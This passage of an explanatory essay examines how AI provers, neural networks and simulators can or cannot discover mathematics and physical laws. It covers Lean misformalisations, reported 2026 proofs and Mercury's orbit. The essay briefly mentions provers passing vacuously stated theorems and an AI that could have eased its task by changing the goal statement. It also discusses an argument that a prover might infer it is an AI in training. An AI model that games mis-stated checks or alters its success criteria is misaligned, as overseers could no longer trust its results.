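Here succ(x, f) is the probability that prover f finds a correct proof of x, and ε is a small tolerance. With ε = 0.05, a prover that succeeds on x 40% of the time must succeed on y between 35% and 45% of the time. The framework assumes that a program can efficiently list the neighbours of any theorem, and its conjecturing methods use that list to find new statements. The links reflect similar difficulty, so a dull theorem and an important one can be neighbours if each prover succeeds on both about equally often.

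### What a proof checker cannot check

Even when people have chosen the problem, they can state it incorrectly in Lean. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and subtraction among them stops at zero, so 0 − 1 is 0. The statement that n − 1 + 1 = n for every natural number n is therefore false in Lean, because when n = 0 the left side is 0 + 1, which is 1. Anyone who wrote the statement on paper probably meant something true. A prover that returns the counterexample n = 0 is correct by Lean's rules, but its answer gives no information about the intended problem. Requiring n to be at least 1 fixes the statement, as does using the integers, where 0 − 1 is −1.

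The opposite mistake is more dangerous because it looks like success. Suppose somebody writes "every natural number n with n − 5 < 0 is prime". On paper, the condition means that n is less than 5, and the claim is false because 4 is not prime. In Lean, n − 5 is never below zero, so no number meets the condition, the claim has no counterexample, and the kernel will accept a proof.

Real collections of problems contain both kinds of error. Hubert and colleagues found statements in miniF2F that a prover could disprove, and others whose assumptions contradicted each other, so that any conclusion followed. They tested AlphaProof on a corrected version, and they also found several wrong translations in the Putnam set. Their own translator got only 60% of a sample of Olympiad problems right on a single attempt. AlphaProof must therefore have settled many statements that no mathematician had meant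 to pose, and the team reports that it often resolved the incorrect ones quickly. These errors did no harm in training, where any well-formed statement provides practice, but they would matter a great deal to someone who wanted the answer to the original question.

Lean can help with part of the problem. To improve their translator, Hubert and colleagues had AlphaProof try to prove that the translator's version of a statement was equivalent to an expert's. Such a proof shows that the two formal statements agree, but someone still has to check that one of them means what people intended. Simulators present a similar difficulty, because they can run the wrong rule perfectly without any warning.

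Definitions also come from outside the game. When the team built AlphaProof, Mathlib lacked much of the geometry that Olympiad problems use, including incircles and congruence, which made it impractical to state many of the questions. Hubert and colleagues describe competition mathematics as working within a fixed library of concepts, while research keeps adding to the library. They call mathematical taste an open question. Their training program had a measure of "interestingness", but it depended on how often AlphaProof had tried and solved a problem.

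### Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis

By late 2026, AI systems had moved from competition problems to some of the most famous questions in mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven Millennium Prize Problems. One of them concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The question is whether smooth motion in three dimensions can break down, for example with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that it can.

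International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that the solution describes a vortex that tightens and spins ever faster while the fluid's total energy stays finite. OpenAI first had nearly 100 agents work for 50 hours on the related Euler equations, then had about 10,000 work on Navier–Stokes. Those agents produced the proof in 88 hours, and another model took 17 more hours to write it in Lean. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) put the cost of the Navier–Stokes computation at $6 million to $10 million at OpenAI's public prices.

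On the day of the announcement, Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called the proof by far the most important yet from an AI model, if it held up to further scrutiny. Two weeks later, Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, told NPR that the Lean code compiled as expected and that mathematicians seemed to agree the proof was correct. They were learning little else from the 166-page manuscript, which he said was "not written for humans". The Clay Mathematics Institute has been more cautious. Its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) described the problem in September as "apparently" settled, and the institute was still writing of "claims" in December.

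OpenAI's agents also had help from the outside world in choosing the problem. The company began its effort after hearing rumours on 1 September that two Millennium problems had been solved. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who were also using AI tools, had been getting close to finding a breakdown of the equations by following a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started. Buckmaster told NPR that he believes OpenAI knew much more about their approach than it admitted; OpenAI denies using the pair's prompts or proofs. Even on OpenAI's account, it learned from the rumours that some very hard problems had come within reach, which it couldn't easily have worked out from the axioms.

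In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a 79-page paper claiming that, under the equations, an initially calm fluid with no outside force acting on it can reach infinite speed. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why*, the proof depends on a numerical certificate that the pair had not yet released. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that nobody outside the team had checked the claim.

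On the same day, 20 November, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with an internal version of Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, is a claim about where the zeta function can equal zero, which determines how far the count of prime numbers can differ from a standard estimate. The formal proof is about 17 million lines long. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative certified it the next day.

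That certification directly addressed the problem of wrong statements. Hindustan Times points out that Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, so somebody has to confirm that the statement is the real problem. The newspaper added that nobody outside the two teams had yet reported doing this, but the certifiers had already done it for the Riemann hypothesis. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had reported the addition of a formal statement of the hypothesis to Mathlib well before the proof appeared. International Business Times says that two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's version, and that separate checkers then validated the proof. People had fixed the winning condition in advance, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have made the task easier by changing it.

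Claude had help finding the proof, however. Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. After that, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me", and he admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago compared the achievement to finding the right volume in a library that holds every possible book. The comparison suits a closed game because the axioms already determine which volumes contain valid proofs and the checker can verify them, but the library is so vast that finding one takes enormous skill or computation.

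Mathematicians disagree about how much such a find is worth. James Maynard of the University of Oxford was almost certain that the proof was correct, but said of the hypothesis, "We really wanted to know why it was true." The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) acknowledges the formal verification and says that its prize rules concern both correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding. On that view, the Lean verification meets only the first criterion. The rules also require publication in a suitable journal and at least two years of scrutiny, according to Dagens PS's *AI-beviset för Riemannhypotesen håller*.

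### From the equation to the fluid

The Navier–Stokes result also shows how a discovery in mathematics can differ from one in physics. Engineers use the equations every day, but the equations treat a fluid as a continuous substance, while water consists of molecules. No real vortex can reach infinite speed. If the theorem is correct, then either real fluids never start in the state it describes, or the equations stop describing them accurately before the singularity forms. Checking the proof in Lean can't show which is true, because the proof uses no observations of real fluids.

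A mathematician could change the term for viscosity, the fluid's internal friction, so that the equations no longer matched any known liquid, and then ask the same mathematical question. Lean could check a proof about the altered equations just as well. The only reason to care more about the original equations is that people have measured fluids and found that they work. Buckmaster told NPR that understanding the equations better could lead to better models of turbulence and of lift on aircraft. This is plausible because a theorem can show physicists where the equations might fail, though they would still have to check.

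### What theorems reveal about their source

A prover's training data do come from the real world in one respect, because people chose the problems. Writers on AI risk have argued over what follows from this. A system trained to superintelligence on nothing but theorems might try to work out where the theorems came from and why it received these and not others. The selection would contain many hints about the process that produced it, and a strong enough mind might conclude that it was an AI in training on Earth. On this view, inferring hidden causes from observations, a basic task of science, is also part of how humans do mathematics and may be impossible to separate from it.

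AlphaProof's 80 million statements do contain information about the outside world, because they reflect the taste of the people who set competitions and the typical mistakes of a language model. A prover may even benefit from learning some of it. Competition problems nearly always have a fairly short solution, and a network that has learned this will search better. But learning to expect short solutions is far from having a theory about examiners, let alone about the world as a whole.

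The reply in that debate was that the answer depends on how powerful the system is and how it was built. A mind that never generalises beyond theorems might still become far better than any human at traditional mathematics. The answer would change if people used the prover to speed up calculations about the real world, such as what a particular language model would say next, because the theorems would then be about that world. The argument shows that a superhuman prover could come to model its surroundings, but not that it would have to. AlphaProof does little to settle the question, because its network was trained on human writing before it proved anything.

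### How much of the claim survives

The modelling claim fails for the task of proving a given formal statement. The second step, that self-play teaches a program only about the world whose rule generates the play, is still true, but it isn't an obstacle here because the theorem is about that same world. A program that works in Lean is working in that world, so it doesn't need to know anything about fluids to prove a theorem about a fluid equation.

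Whether all of mathematics is like this depends on what its target world is. If mathematicians are discovering what follows from their axioms, the proof game covers everything they could in principle find. But many of them think they are discovering facts about the natural numbers, and no single proof game covers all of those facts. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that if a set of axioms is consistent, strong enough for basic arithmetic and simple enough for a computer to list, some statement about the natural numbers can be neither proved nor disproved from it. A prover that works on such a statement will search forever. A new axiom could settle the question, but nobody could use the old axioms to prove that the new one is true.

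A weaker version of the modelling claim still holds for choosing statements and definitions. To be useful to mathematicians, a system needs an accurate idea of what they mean by a question and which answers would help them, and so far it has got this from their writings and instructions. A fairer test of self-play would be to give a program the axioms but no other human mathematics, and see whether it came up with prime numbers or continuous functions by itself. AlphaProof, the conjecturing systems and the models behind the results of 2026 all started with far more than the axioms.

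## How far observation and reasoning alone can fix a physical law

Physicists, unlike mathematicians, need observations, but people disagree about how many. Eliezer Yudkowsky made a bold case that very few are enough in *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story set in a world where the average IQ is 140. People there notice stars flickering in a pattern that is aimed at Earth and carries one bit a second. After seven weeks they have about half a megabyte of data, which they come to think is a picture of objects in another universe. A second picture arrives ten years later, then several more, and from these few pictures they work out much of that universe's physics.

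Yudkowsky argued that even Einstein used his data very wastefully. He wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have general relativity (Einstein's 1915 theory that gravity is the curvature of space and time) as "a hypothesis under direct consideration" by the third frame. He added that it might guess the theory from one frame if it also saw how a blade of grass bends.

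His two reasons were that the laws of physics are short and that Bernhard Riemann had invented the geometry of curved spaces before Einstein needed it. The upper limit on what data can reveal is also far higher than people assume. A single photograph holds millions of bits. One bit can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability, so 30 ideal bits could pick one theory out of a billion equally likely ones.

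But the bits have to be the right ones, which the story's plot shows better than its moral does. The first picture was consistent with two rival theories, and most of the planet's best minds worked for years without being able to decide between them, until the first 128 bits of the second picture settled the question. The third picture then forced a major revision of the winning theory.

### What three frames of an apple contain

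The computational physicist who blogs as titotal replied in 2023 with an estimate of what such a machine could learn from each frame. The first image rules out an enormous number of possible worlds, as titotal readily grants. In a second image, where the apple has turned slightly, marks near the middle of a red patch have moved further than marks near its edge. Some marks have vanished on one side and new ones have appeared on the other. From this the machine could guess that it is looking at a solid object in three dimensions. A third frame gives it a first idea of acceleration. If the apple is at heights x₁, x₂ and x₃ in frames a time Δt apart, its acceleration is roughly

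(x₃ − 2x₂ + x₁) / Δt²

Suppose a video runs at 30 frames a second and each measured height has an error of one millimetre. An estimate of gravitational acceleration from three frames is then typically off by 2.2 metres per second squared, when the true value is 9.8. Testing whether the acceleration is constant requires at least four frames. More frames make the estimate more precise, but the gains shrink quickly, and titotal asks what frame 2,001 could add to the first 2,000.

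Constant acceleration is still a long way from Newton's law of gravity, in which any two masses attract each other with a force proportional to m₁m₂/r². Two apples that fall side by side even seem to contradict the law, because both head for the floor and neither moves towards the other. They do attract each other. But for two 100-gram apples half a metre apart the force is under 3 × 10⁻¹² newtons, and a gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder. In ten seconds of undisturbed attraction, each apple would move just over a nanometre. (titotal's own figure is about ten times smaller, an apparent slip that doesn't affect the argument.)

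To explain the fall by Newton's law, the machine would have to assume an unseen object about 10²⁵ times heavier than the apple, with its centre millions of times further away than anything in view. It could more simply assume that the floor pulls on everything with a constant force, or that the camera is aboard an accelerating spaceship. The grass doesn't help either, because its weight and stiffness are unknown, and a heavy, stiff blade can bend just like a light, floppy one.

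titotal had also played a trick on the reader. The apple and the grass in the post were computer graphics, made with code that contained neither Newton's law of gravity nor Einstein's. A machine that deduced general relativity from those pictures would have been wrong about the world they came from.

### Theories that predict the same picture

Bayes's theorem states the difficulty exactly. For two theories A and B and some data D,

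P(A | D) / P(B | D) = P(A) / P(B) × P(D | A) / P(D | B)

The posterior odds of two theories equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. The prior odds compare the theories before the data come in, and the likelihood ratio compares how probable each theory made the data. If both theories made the data equally probable, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. For example, someone who can't tell from wet pavement whether it rained or a street-cleaning lorry passed won't find out by taking more photographs of the same pavement.

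Newton's and Einstein's predictions for a falling apple differ by a fraction of order GM/(Rc²), where G is the gravitational constant, M and R are the Earth's mass and radius, and c is the speed of light. At the Earth's surface this fraction is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the predictions for a one-metre fall differ by 0.7 nanometres. If one pixel of the video covers a millimetre, that difference is less than a millionth of a pixel, which is too small to see.

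In principle, a viewer could average over many frames, but if each frame had an independent error of one millimetre, it would take about 4.5 trillion frames, or nearly 5,000 years of video, to triple the odds of Einstein's theory over Newton's. The viewer would also need to know Newton's prediction to within a nanometre. It doesn't, because it learned the strength of gravity by watching this apple, so Einstein's correction would look like a very slightly stronger pull.

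The same problem affects Newton's inverse-square rule. If gravity weakens as 1/r² under one law and as 1/r³ under another, and both give the same pull at the top of a one-metre fall, their predictions for the apple's position differ by at most about 26 nanometres.

The choice between the theories therefore depends entirely on their prior odds. Yudkowsky's standard is Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every theory a computer could run and weights each by its simplicity. Roughly, each extra bit in the shortest program for a theory halves its prior probability. If relativity needed 100 more bits than Newton's theory, it would start at odds of about 10³⁰ to 1 against, and three frames would not change those odds.

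This fits what Yudkowsky wrote, since he allowed that Newtonian mechanics might be the dominant hypothesis. titotal was attacking a stronger reading, in which the machine gives relativity a decent probability after seeing the apple and the grass. On the weaker reading, in which the machine only considers relativity, the observations contribute little, because a machine that can consider every computable theory is already considering relativity before it sees any images.

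### Why Mercury's orbit could decide

Astronomers did eventually find data that separated the two theories. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts a little with every orbit, and Newton's theory left 43 arcseconds of that shift per century unexplained (titotal gives 38). That is about a hundredth of a degree. General relativity adds to each orbit an angle of

6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

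Here M is the mass of the Sun, a is half the longest diameter of the orbit, and e measures how elongated the orbit is. For Mercury the result is 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit. Mercury completes 415 orbits in a century, so the total is about 43 arcseconds per century.

Relativistic effects are only modestly stronger for Mercury than for the apple. The ratio GM/(rc²) for Mercury and the Sun is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, some 37 times the apple's. But the apple hits the ground in half a second, whereas the shift in Mercury's orbit adds up with each revolution. In a century it moves the orbit's closest point to the Sun by nearly 10,000 kilometres, which astronomers could detect with telescopes and very long records.

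If their measurement were uncertain by 2 arcseconds, the likelihood ratio in favour of relativity over Newton's theory would be around 10¹⁰⁰, enough to outweigh more than 300 bits of extra complexity. These odds are too extreme to take literally, since an overlooked mistake would be far more probable, but they show how strongly one suitable measurement can favour one theory over another.

Astronomers could also keep Newton's theory and add a planet, which they named Vulcan. That approach had worked in 1846, when they found Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Tom Zahavy argues, in the paper described by The Decoder, that an AI built to reduce its prediction errors would also have added a planet instead of rethinking space and time.

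The arithmetic partly supports him. Suppose an unseen planet, Vulcan, of unknown mass and orbit could equally well have shifted Mercury's orbit by any amount up to 400 arcseconds per century. Relativity allowed only a shift of 43, so the measurement favours relativity, but only by about 80 to 1. Anyone who began with far more confidence in an ordinary planet than in curved space would have kept looking for Vulcan.

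Vulcan could not explain the bending of starlight, however. Einstein's theory predicted that light grazing the Sun would bend by 1.75 arcseconds, twice a Newtonian estimate, and Arthur Eddington, Frank Dyson and their colleagues tested this during a solar eclipse in 1919. *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (Science 2.0, 2026) classes the eclipse result as a real prediction and Mercury as a postdiction, because astronomers had known about Mercury's discrepancy for decades. Bayes's theorem has no term for the date of a measurement, but the date matters in practice because a theorist can adjust a theory to fit a known number. Einstein made no such adjustment to get his figure of 43 arcseconds per century for Mercury.

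Proposing a theory can take much less evidence than confirming it. Quantum gravity, the attempt to combine relativity with quantum mechanics, is a current example. Physicists already have string theory and loop quantum gravity but, as Science 2.0 points out, they lack the experimental evidence to choose between them.

AI can now help add candidate theories. According to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026), the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran posted an 83-page proposal in November, written with extensive help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. He claims that it gives finite answers where calculations usually give infinities, and it reproduces Einstein's equations at low energies. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim pointed to problems introduced by the AI, and Peter Woit, a longstanding critic of string theory, called the proposal a "publicity stunt".

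Even if the mathematics holds up, agreement with Einstein's equations at low energies isn't evidence for the proposal over any rival that also reproduces them, because the likelihood ratio is 1, as it was for the apple.

### Two laws, one orbit

Even long and precise records, like those of Mercury, cannot always settle which law is correct. Yuan and Liu (2026) give a simple example in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* An object moves round a fixed centre at distance 1 and speed 1. The pull on it could follow an inverse-square law, 1/r², or grow in proportion to r, like the pull of a spring. At distance 1 both pulls equal 1, so both laws produce the same circle with the same timing. If the two laws were equally likely beforehand, even an endless recording of this motion without measurement error would leave them equally likely.

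Computing on the recording cannot add information about the law either, by the data processing inequality. Yuan and Liu prove a general version for any learning method. If two laws give the same readings in every experiment that the equipment allows, neither more data of the same kind nor a larger model can reduce the learner's worst-case error below a fixed level.

The two laws predict the same acceleration at distance 1 and different accelerations at every other distance. An object released from rest at distance 2 accelerates inwards at 1/4 under the inverse-square law and at 2 under the spring law. After 0.4 units of time, the two predicted distances differ by 0.138. If each reading has a typical error of 0.1, choosing the law whose prediction is closer to the reading gives the wrong law about 24% of the time after one release, and about 1.5% of the time if the readings from ten releases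 are averaged.

An experimenter can arrange such a release, but sometimes the variety occurs naturally. A second planet at a different distance would have been enough here, since under the spring law every orbit takes the same time, whatever its size. Astronomers could watch several planets at different distances, on orbits that weren't perfect circles, which is a large part of why observation alone got as far as it did with gravity. The apple provides much less variety because it stays within a metre or two of one spot on the Earth's surface.

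### A transformer that learned orbits

A learner might still miss the law even with enough varied orbits. In the 1600s Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses and could predict them well, and Newton later explained the ellipses by a force. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network trained to predict orbits would also find the force that explains them.

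They simulated planets orbiting suns under Newton's laws, with starting conditions chosen to resemble known planetary systems, and turned each system into a sequence of 1,000 observations. They trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind language models, on 10 million of these sequences. Its predictions of the next position reached an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect, and it could continue orbits accurately for a long time in systems it had never seen.

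The researchers then gave the network a new task that would be easy for anyone who knew Newton's laws. They trained it a little further on 1% of the true forces in our solar system and had it predict the rest. The predictions were poor. They repeated this with 10,000 simulated solar systems and used symbolic regression, an automatic search for a formula that fits, to find the law of gravity implied by the network's predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different laws, all of them nonsense. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), and three of the five did not include distance at all. The same search found Newton's law every time when applied to a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

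One part of this test seems too hard. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path, for the same reason that heavy and light bodies fall at the same rate, but the force on the planet is proportional to that mass. The orbits therefore contained very little evidence about the planet's mass, which the comparison model was given. This can't explain why distance was missing, though, because the network had the positions of both the planet and the sun.

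The researchers found a similar pattern in the board game Othello. Networks trained on lists of moves nearly always proposed a legal next move. When the researchers trained one to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board with the same legal moves as the real one, so it had learned as much about the board as its training task required.

### The replies of 2026

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argued that the network had failed because of how Vafa's team set it up. The team had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide, and the network treated every bin as a separate symbol, so at the start of training it had no information that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues examined the published network and found that its internal map of positions was still imprecise, with an R² of only 0.86. With positions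 this imprecise, the network could hardly compute the planet's distance from the sun.

The researchers replaced the bins with ordinary numbers, but small errors then grew until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the positions during training fixed this and made predictions better than they had been with bins. Newton's law still did not appear. Given the last 100 positions, the network had apparently learned Kepler's method. The researchers could read the dimensions of the ellipse from its internal activity with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with an R² of only about 0.9.

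The picture reversed when they let the network see just the two latest positions. Now the force had an R² of about 0.999 and the ellipse about 0.9. The acceleration formula for the apple, turned round, explains why:

x₃ ≈ 2x₂ − x₁ + aΔt²

A network given only two positions, x₁ and x₂, has to work out the acceleration a, and so in effect the force, whereas a network given 100 positions can fit a curve and extend it.

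This reply shows that a general-purpose network can arrive at the force from ordinary simulated orbits, so the earlier failure was at least partly due to the learner rather than the data. But the researchers chose two positions because they knew that Newton's law needs exactly two, which gave the network a small part of the answer. Their orbits were also simpler, with one planet at a time and the same strength of gravity in every system, so there were no masses to find. As they acknowledge, they had to know that they were looking for a force, and the network did not produce an equation. Vafa and colleagues had already objected to this kind of evidence because a quantity can be readable inside a network without the network using it on new tasks.

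The Kepler-style network predicted orbits better than the Newtonian, force-based one because its ellipses were less sensitive to noise than step-by-step forces. A researcher who chose between the two by their accuracy on orbits would have rejected the Newtonian network, so better prediction does not always lead to better understanding. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian network would do better in situations unlike its training data.

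*JEPA-Anything* (2026) reports a related success with a different kind of model, which predicts its own internal summary of what comes next. The researchers trained it on simulated positions and velocities without labelling any physical quantities. They then compared frequencies in its internal activity with the sizes of the orbits and found a fitted exponent of −1.4991, which closely matches Kepler's rule that the frequency f of an orbit of size a is proportional to a^−1.5.

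That pattern describes the motion, not the force, but a person can derive the force law from it in one line of algebra. If the force weakens as 1/rⁿ, the frequency of a circular orbit of radius a is proportional to a^(−(n+1)/2), so an exponent of −1.4991 gives n = 1.998. The model had extracted the pattern needed to find the inverse-square law. But the researchers knew which two quantities to compare, and physicists have known the answer for over 300 years.

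### Physics with a cut-off date

Nobody could tell a machine where to look for an unknown law. The closest anyone can come to recreating that situation with a famous theory is to hide the answer. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, Demis Hassabis proposed in February 2026 to train an AI only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive something like general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. He would count success as artificial general intelligence. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld, 2025) had already proposed a test of superintelligence based on creative and disruptive insights such as relativity.

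A model in Hassabis's test would have far more to work with than three frames of an apple. The writings of 1911 contained centuries of astronomy, including the 43 arcseconds per century in the shift of Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory couldn't explain. They also contained a contradiction between Einstein's special relativity of 1905, which allows no influence to travel faster than light, and Newton's theory, in which gravity acts instantly at any distance.

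Einstein approached general relativity by imagining a physicist in an accelerating lift in space, who could not tell the acceleration from gravity. The lift is the same scenario as titotal's spaceship, which was one more rival explanation that the machine with the webcam could not rule out from the video. Einstein used the impossibility of telling the two apart as a principle on which to build his theory.

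If a model did reach general relativity, it could check the theory at once against Mercury's known orbit, but it would have to wait for an eclipse to test the predicted bending of starlight. Success would show that a model can, as Einstein did, get a long way by reasoning carefully from a rich record of past measurements, but not that webcam footage would be enough.

The examiners would also need to be careful not to supply information about the answer themselves. If a model wrote a thousand theories and someone who knew the answer picked the right one, that choice alone could supply about ten bits.

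Several groups have trained models on old texts, though none of the cut-off dates quite matches. AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?* reports that, for Machina Mirabilis, Michael Hla trained a model with 3.3 billion parameters on about 22 billion tokens from before 1900. That model would have to discover special relativity first. AlphaNeural's *gpt1905 d34* describes a similar model trained on some 40 billion tokens from before 1905. Its training data includes text about Max Planck's early work and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the electron, but none about special relativity.

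The largest of these models is talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, according to *Introducing talkie*. The software developer Simon Willison quotes its makers, who list Hassabis's question among their research aims. Talkie can't be used for the test, because many English books and newspapers had explained general relativity by 1930.

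All three are small by current standards, and much of the physics and geometry Einstein needed was in German, so a failure by any of them would be weak evidence that the writings of 1911 were not enough.

A success would raise the opposite doubt, that the model had already seen the answer. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that instructing a modern model to forget everything after a given date doesn't reliably work. Training a model from scratch on old texts is safer, but modern facts can still get in. Old books have to go through text-recognition software, and talkie's makers avoided the newest kind because it can insert modern facts into old pages.

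*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) uses 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025 to check for leaks in TypewriterLM, whose 1913 cut-off is the closest to Hassabis's date. It measures how surprising a description of each event is to the model, and whether the model can answer a question about it. The paper reports that models of this kind generally keep to their cut-off dates, but warns that the measure of surprise can't rule out leaks. A single leaked page on curved space would matter more to the 1911 test than thousands of correctly handled dates.

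*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) treats success on such tests as still hypothetical, and considers what it would mean if AI passed them but produced no comparable new theory. One explanation would be that the theories physics still lacks are too complicated to find, or that no feasible experiment can test them. In that case, a better reasoner might be as stuck as today's physicists.

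## How simulators go wrong

A machine that has run out of measurements to reason about could try to make its own data in a simulator. Isaac King, for example, suggested to Timothy B. Lee that one could simulate physics and train a neural network on the results. King thought the real world differed from chess only in having many more possible moves.

### From a robot hand to a rocket

Lee replied in Understanding AI that this works for simple mechanical tasks. OpenAI had trained a neural network in an imperfect simulation to solve a Rubik's Cube with a robot hand, and the network then worked on a physical hand. Lee mentioned significant caveats, and OpenAI reported in 2019 that the hand succeeded 60% of the time when the scramble took 15 turns to undo, but only 20% of the time with the hardest scrambles. A conventional algorithm worked out which turns to make, so the network only had to learn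 to handle the cube.

Driving is harder to simulate. By 2021 Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, had driven 20 million miles on real roads and 20 billion in simulation. The simulated miles alone were about 25,000 times what a typical American drives in a lifetime. Lee wrote that Waymo's cars crashed much less often than the average human driver, but still had trouble with unusual traffic and directions from police officers. To simulate an officer waving cars through a junction, a programmer would have to simulate how the officer thinks as well as how he moves.

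Lee also pointed out that Waymo's driverless service stayed off freeways. It has carried passengers on them since November 2025, but by then the cars had driven more than 100 million real miles without a driver, and it's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from simulation.

Lee's last case is an AI that designs a rocket by launching it repeatedly in simulation. Nobody can simulate a rocket atom by atom, so the programmers have to leave things out, and they need to know how rockets fail to judge what they can safely omit. Someone might order a part that can't stand the heat, or forget a step in the pre-launch checklist. The fuel might slosh in its tank and push the rocket off course. Lee argues that anyone who understood such a mistake well enough to put it in the simulator could probably avoid making it.

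Lee's argument is too strong for sloshing, which follows from the ordinary laws of fluids. A simulator that treated the fuel as a moving liquid would show sloshing even if the programmers had never thought of it. But a simulator can't treat everything in a rocket in that much detail, so someone has to choose what to model closely. SpaceX lost its second Falcon 1 rocket in 2007 after liquid oxygen sloshed in the upper stage. The company's engineers knew about sloshing but had underestimated the risk. Lee's argument works better for the checklist, because no law of physics would make a simulated engineer forget a step.

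### Four sources of error

These cases go wrong for different reasons, and a faster computer would help with only some of them.

Sometimes nobody knows the physical law that a simulator needs. Physicists don't know what dark matter is made of, for example, so anyone who simulates a galaxy has to assume how dark matter behaves. An agent that trains in the simulated galaxy will learn about that assumption. The data processing inequality implies that no amount of this training can produce evidence about real dark matter.

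Sometimes people know the law but don't have enough computing power to work out its results. Quantum mechanics describes electrons by a wave function, which has a value for every possible arrangement of all the electrons. A water molecule has ten electrons, each with three coordinates. With only ten grid points per coordinate, a table of the wave function would have 10³⁰ entries, far more than all the world's computers could store. Chemists have more efficient methods for a molecule that small. For large ones they usually turn to density functional theory, which replaces the wave function with the overall density of electrons, a function of only three coordinates. But the theory also needs a formula for how the electrons affect one another. Nobody knows the exact formula, so chemists use approximate ones, many of them fitted partly to measurements. If Silver and Sutton's agent took its reward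 from such a materials simulator, it would be learning from one of these approximations.

Stephen Wolfram, in *Can AI Solve Science?*, argues that some of the computation in a simulation can never be avoided. He calls a system computationally irreducible if nobody can predict its behaviour without doing roughly as much computation as the system itself does. A planet on a circular orbit is reducible, because a formula gives its position a million years from now as easily as its position tomorrow. Wolfram thinks most systems with complicated behaviour have no such formula, though they contain "pockets" of reducibility. In his view, science mostly consists of finding those pockets.

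To see whether AI could find shortcuts, Wolfram trained a neural network of about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton. He gave it the first half of each history and had it predict the rest. It got the simple parts right but the complicated parts only vaguely right, and after a small mistake, the rest of its prediction got worse. More training helped, but Wolfram thought that going further probably wouldn't help much.

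Results from one small network can't establish that no shortcut exists, and Wolfram's general principle is a conjecture. Even if he is right, a simulator of an irreducible system can still be accurate, because a programmer who knows the rule can run it one step at a time and get the correct answer. But a real chemical reaction goes through the same steps without a computer, so if the reaction is complicated enough, it may be easier to mix the chemicals than to simulate them.

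A simulator can also go wrong because its starting conditions are wrong, even if its laws are right. Lee's example is a Chinese AI that plans an invasion of Taiwan by fighting digital war games. The simulation would need accurate data on how many troops Taiwan has and where they are, any weapons China hasn't heard about, and morale on both sides. No system can deduce such facts from first principles, and China can't hold practice invasions to collect them.

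In physics, small errors in the starting conditions can be enough to make a simulation go wrong. In the simplest chaotic systems an uncertainty doubles at every step, so an error of one part in a billion grows to cover the whole range of possibilities after 30 steps. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely extends the prediction by only ten steps. LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*, discuss the absurd case of trying to predict their conversation from quantum field theory, which would require measuring the wave function of a cube containing both men before starting the computation.

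Lastly, the simulator may leave out something important. In the early 1980s, computer models of the atmosphere predicted that industrial chlorine compounds would slowly destroy a few per cent of the ozone layer. In 1985, Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone above their station each October had fallen by about a third since the early 1970s. The models had left out chemical reactions that take place on ice particles in polar clouds, so running them on a faster computer would not have corrected the prediction.

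*Discovery Foundation Models* (Yang, Yin and Wu, 2026) states, "A fixed representation cannot express a variable it omits." An agent in an atmospheric model that left out the reactions that cause the ozone hole could have tried any policy on chlorine emissions without ever seeing the hole form.

More computing power and better algorithms can directly help with only one of these four problems, the amount of computation required. Programmers can estimate part of the remaining error without checking the outside world, by making the grid finer and seeing whether the answer changes. That test can't reveal an unknown law, a wrong starting point or a missing reaction, because the answer may settle on the wrong value.

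### Other computers

The programmer George Hotz, who blogs as geohot (2023), gives another reason why games mislead. A Go board is far too small to contain a computer that plays Go, so the rules of Go don't have to describe one. The real world contains computers, so anyone who wants to predict it has to predict them too.

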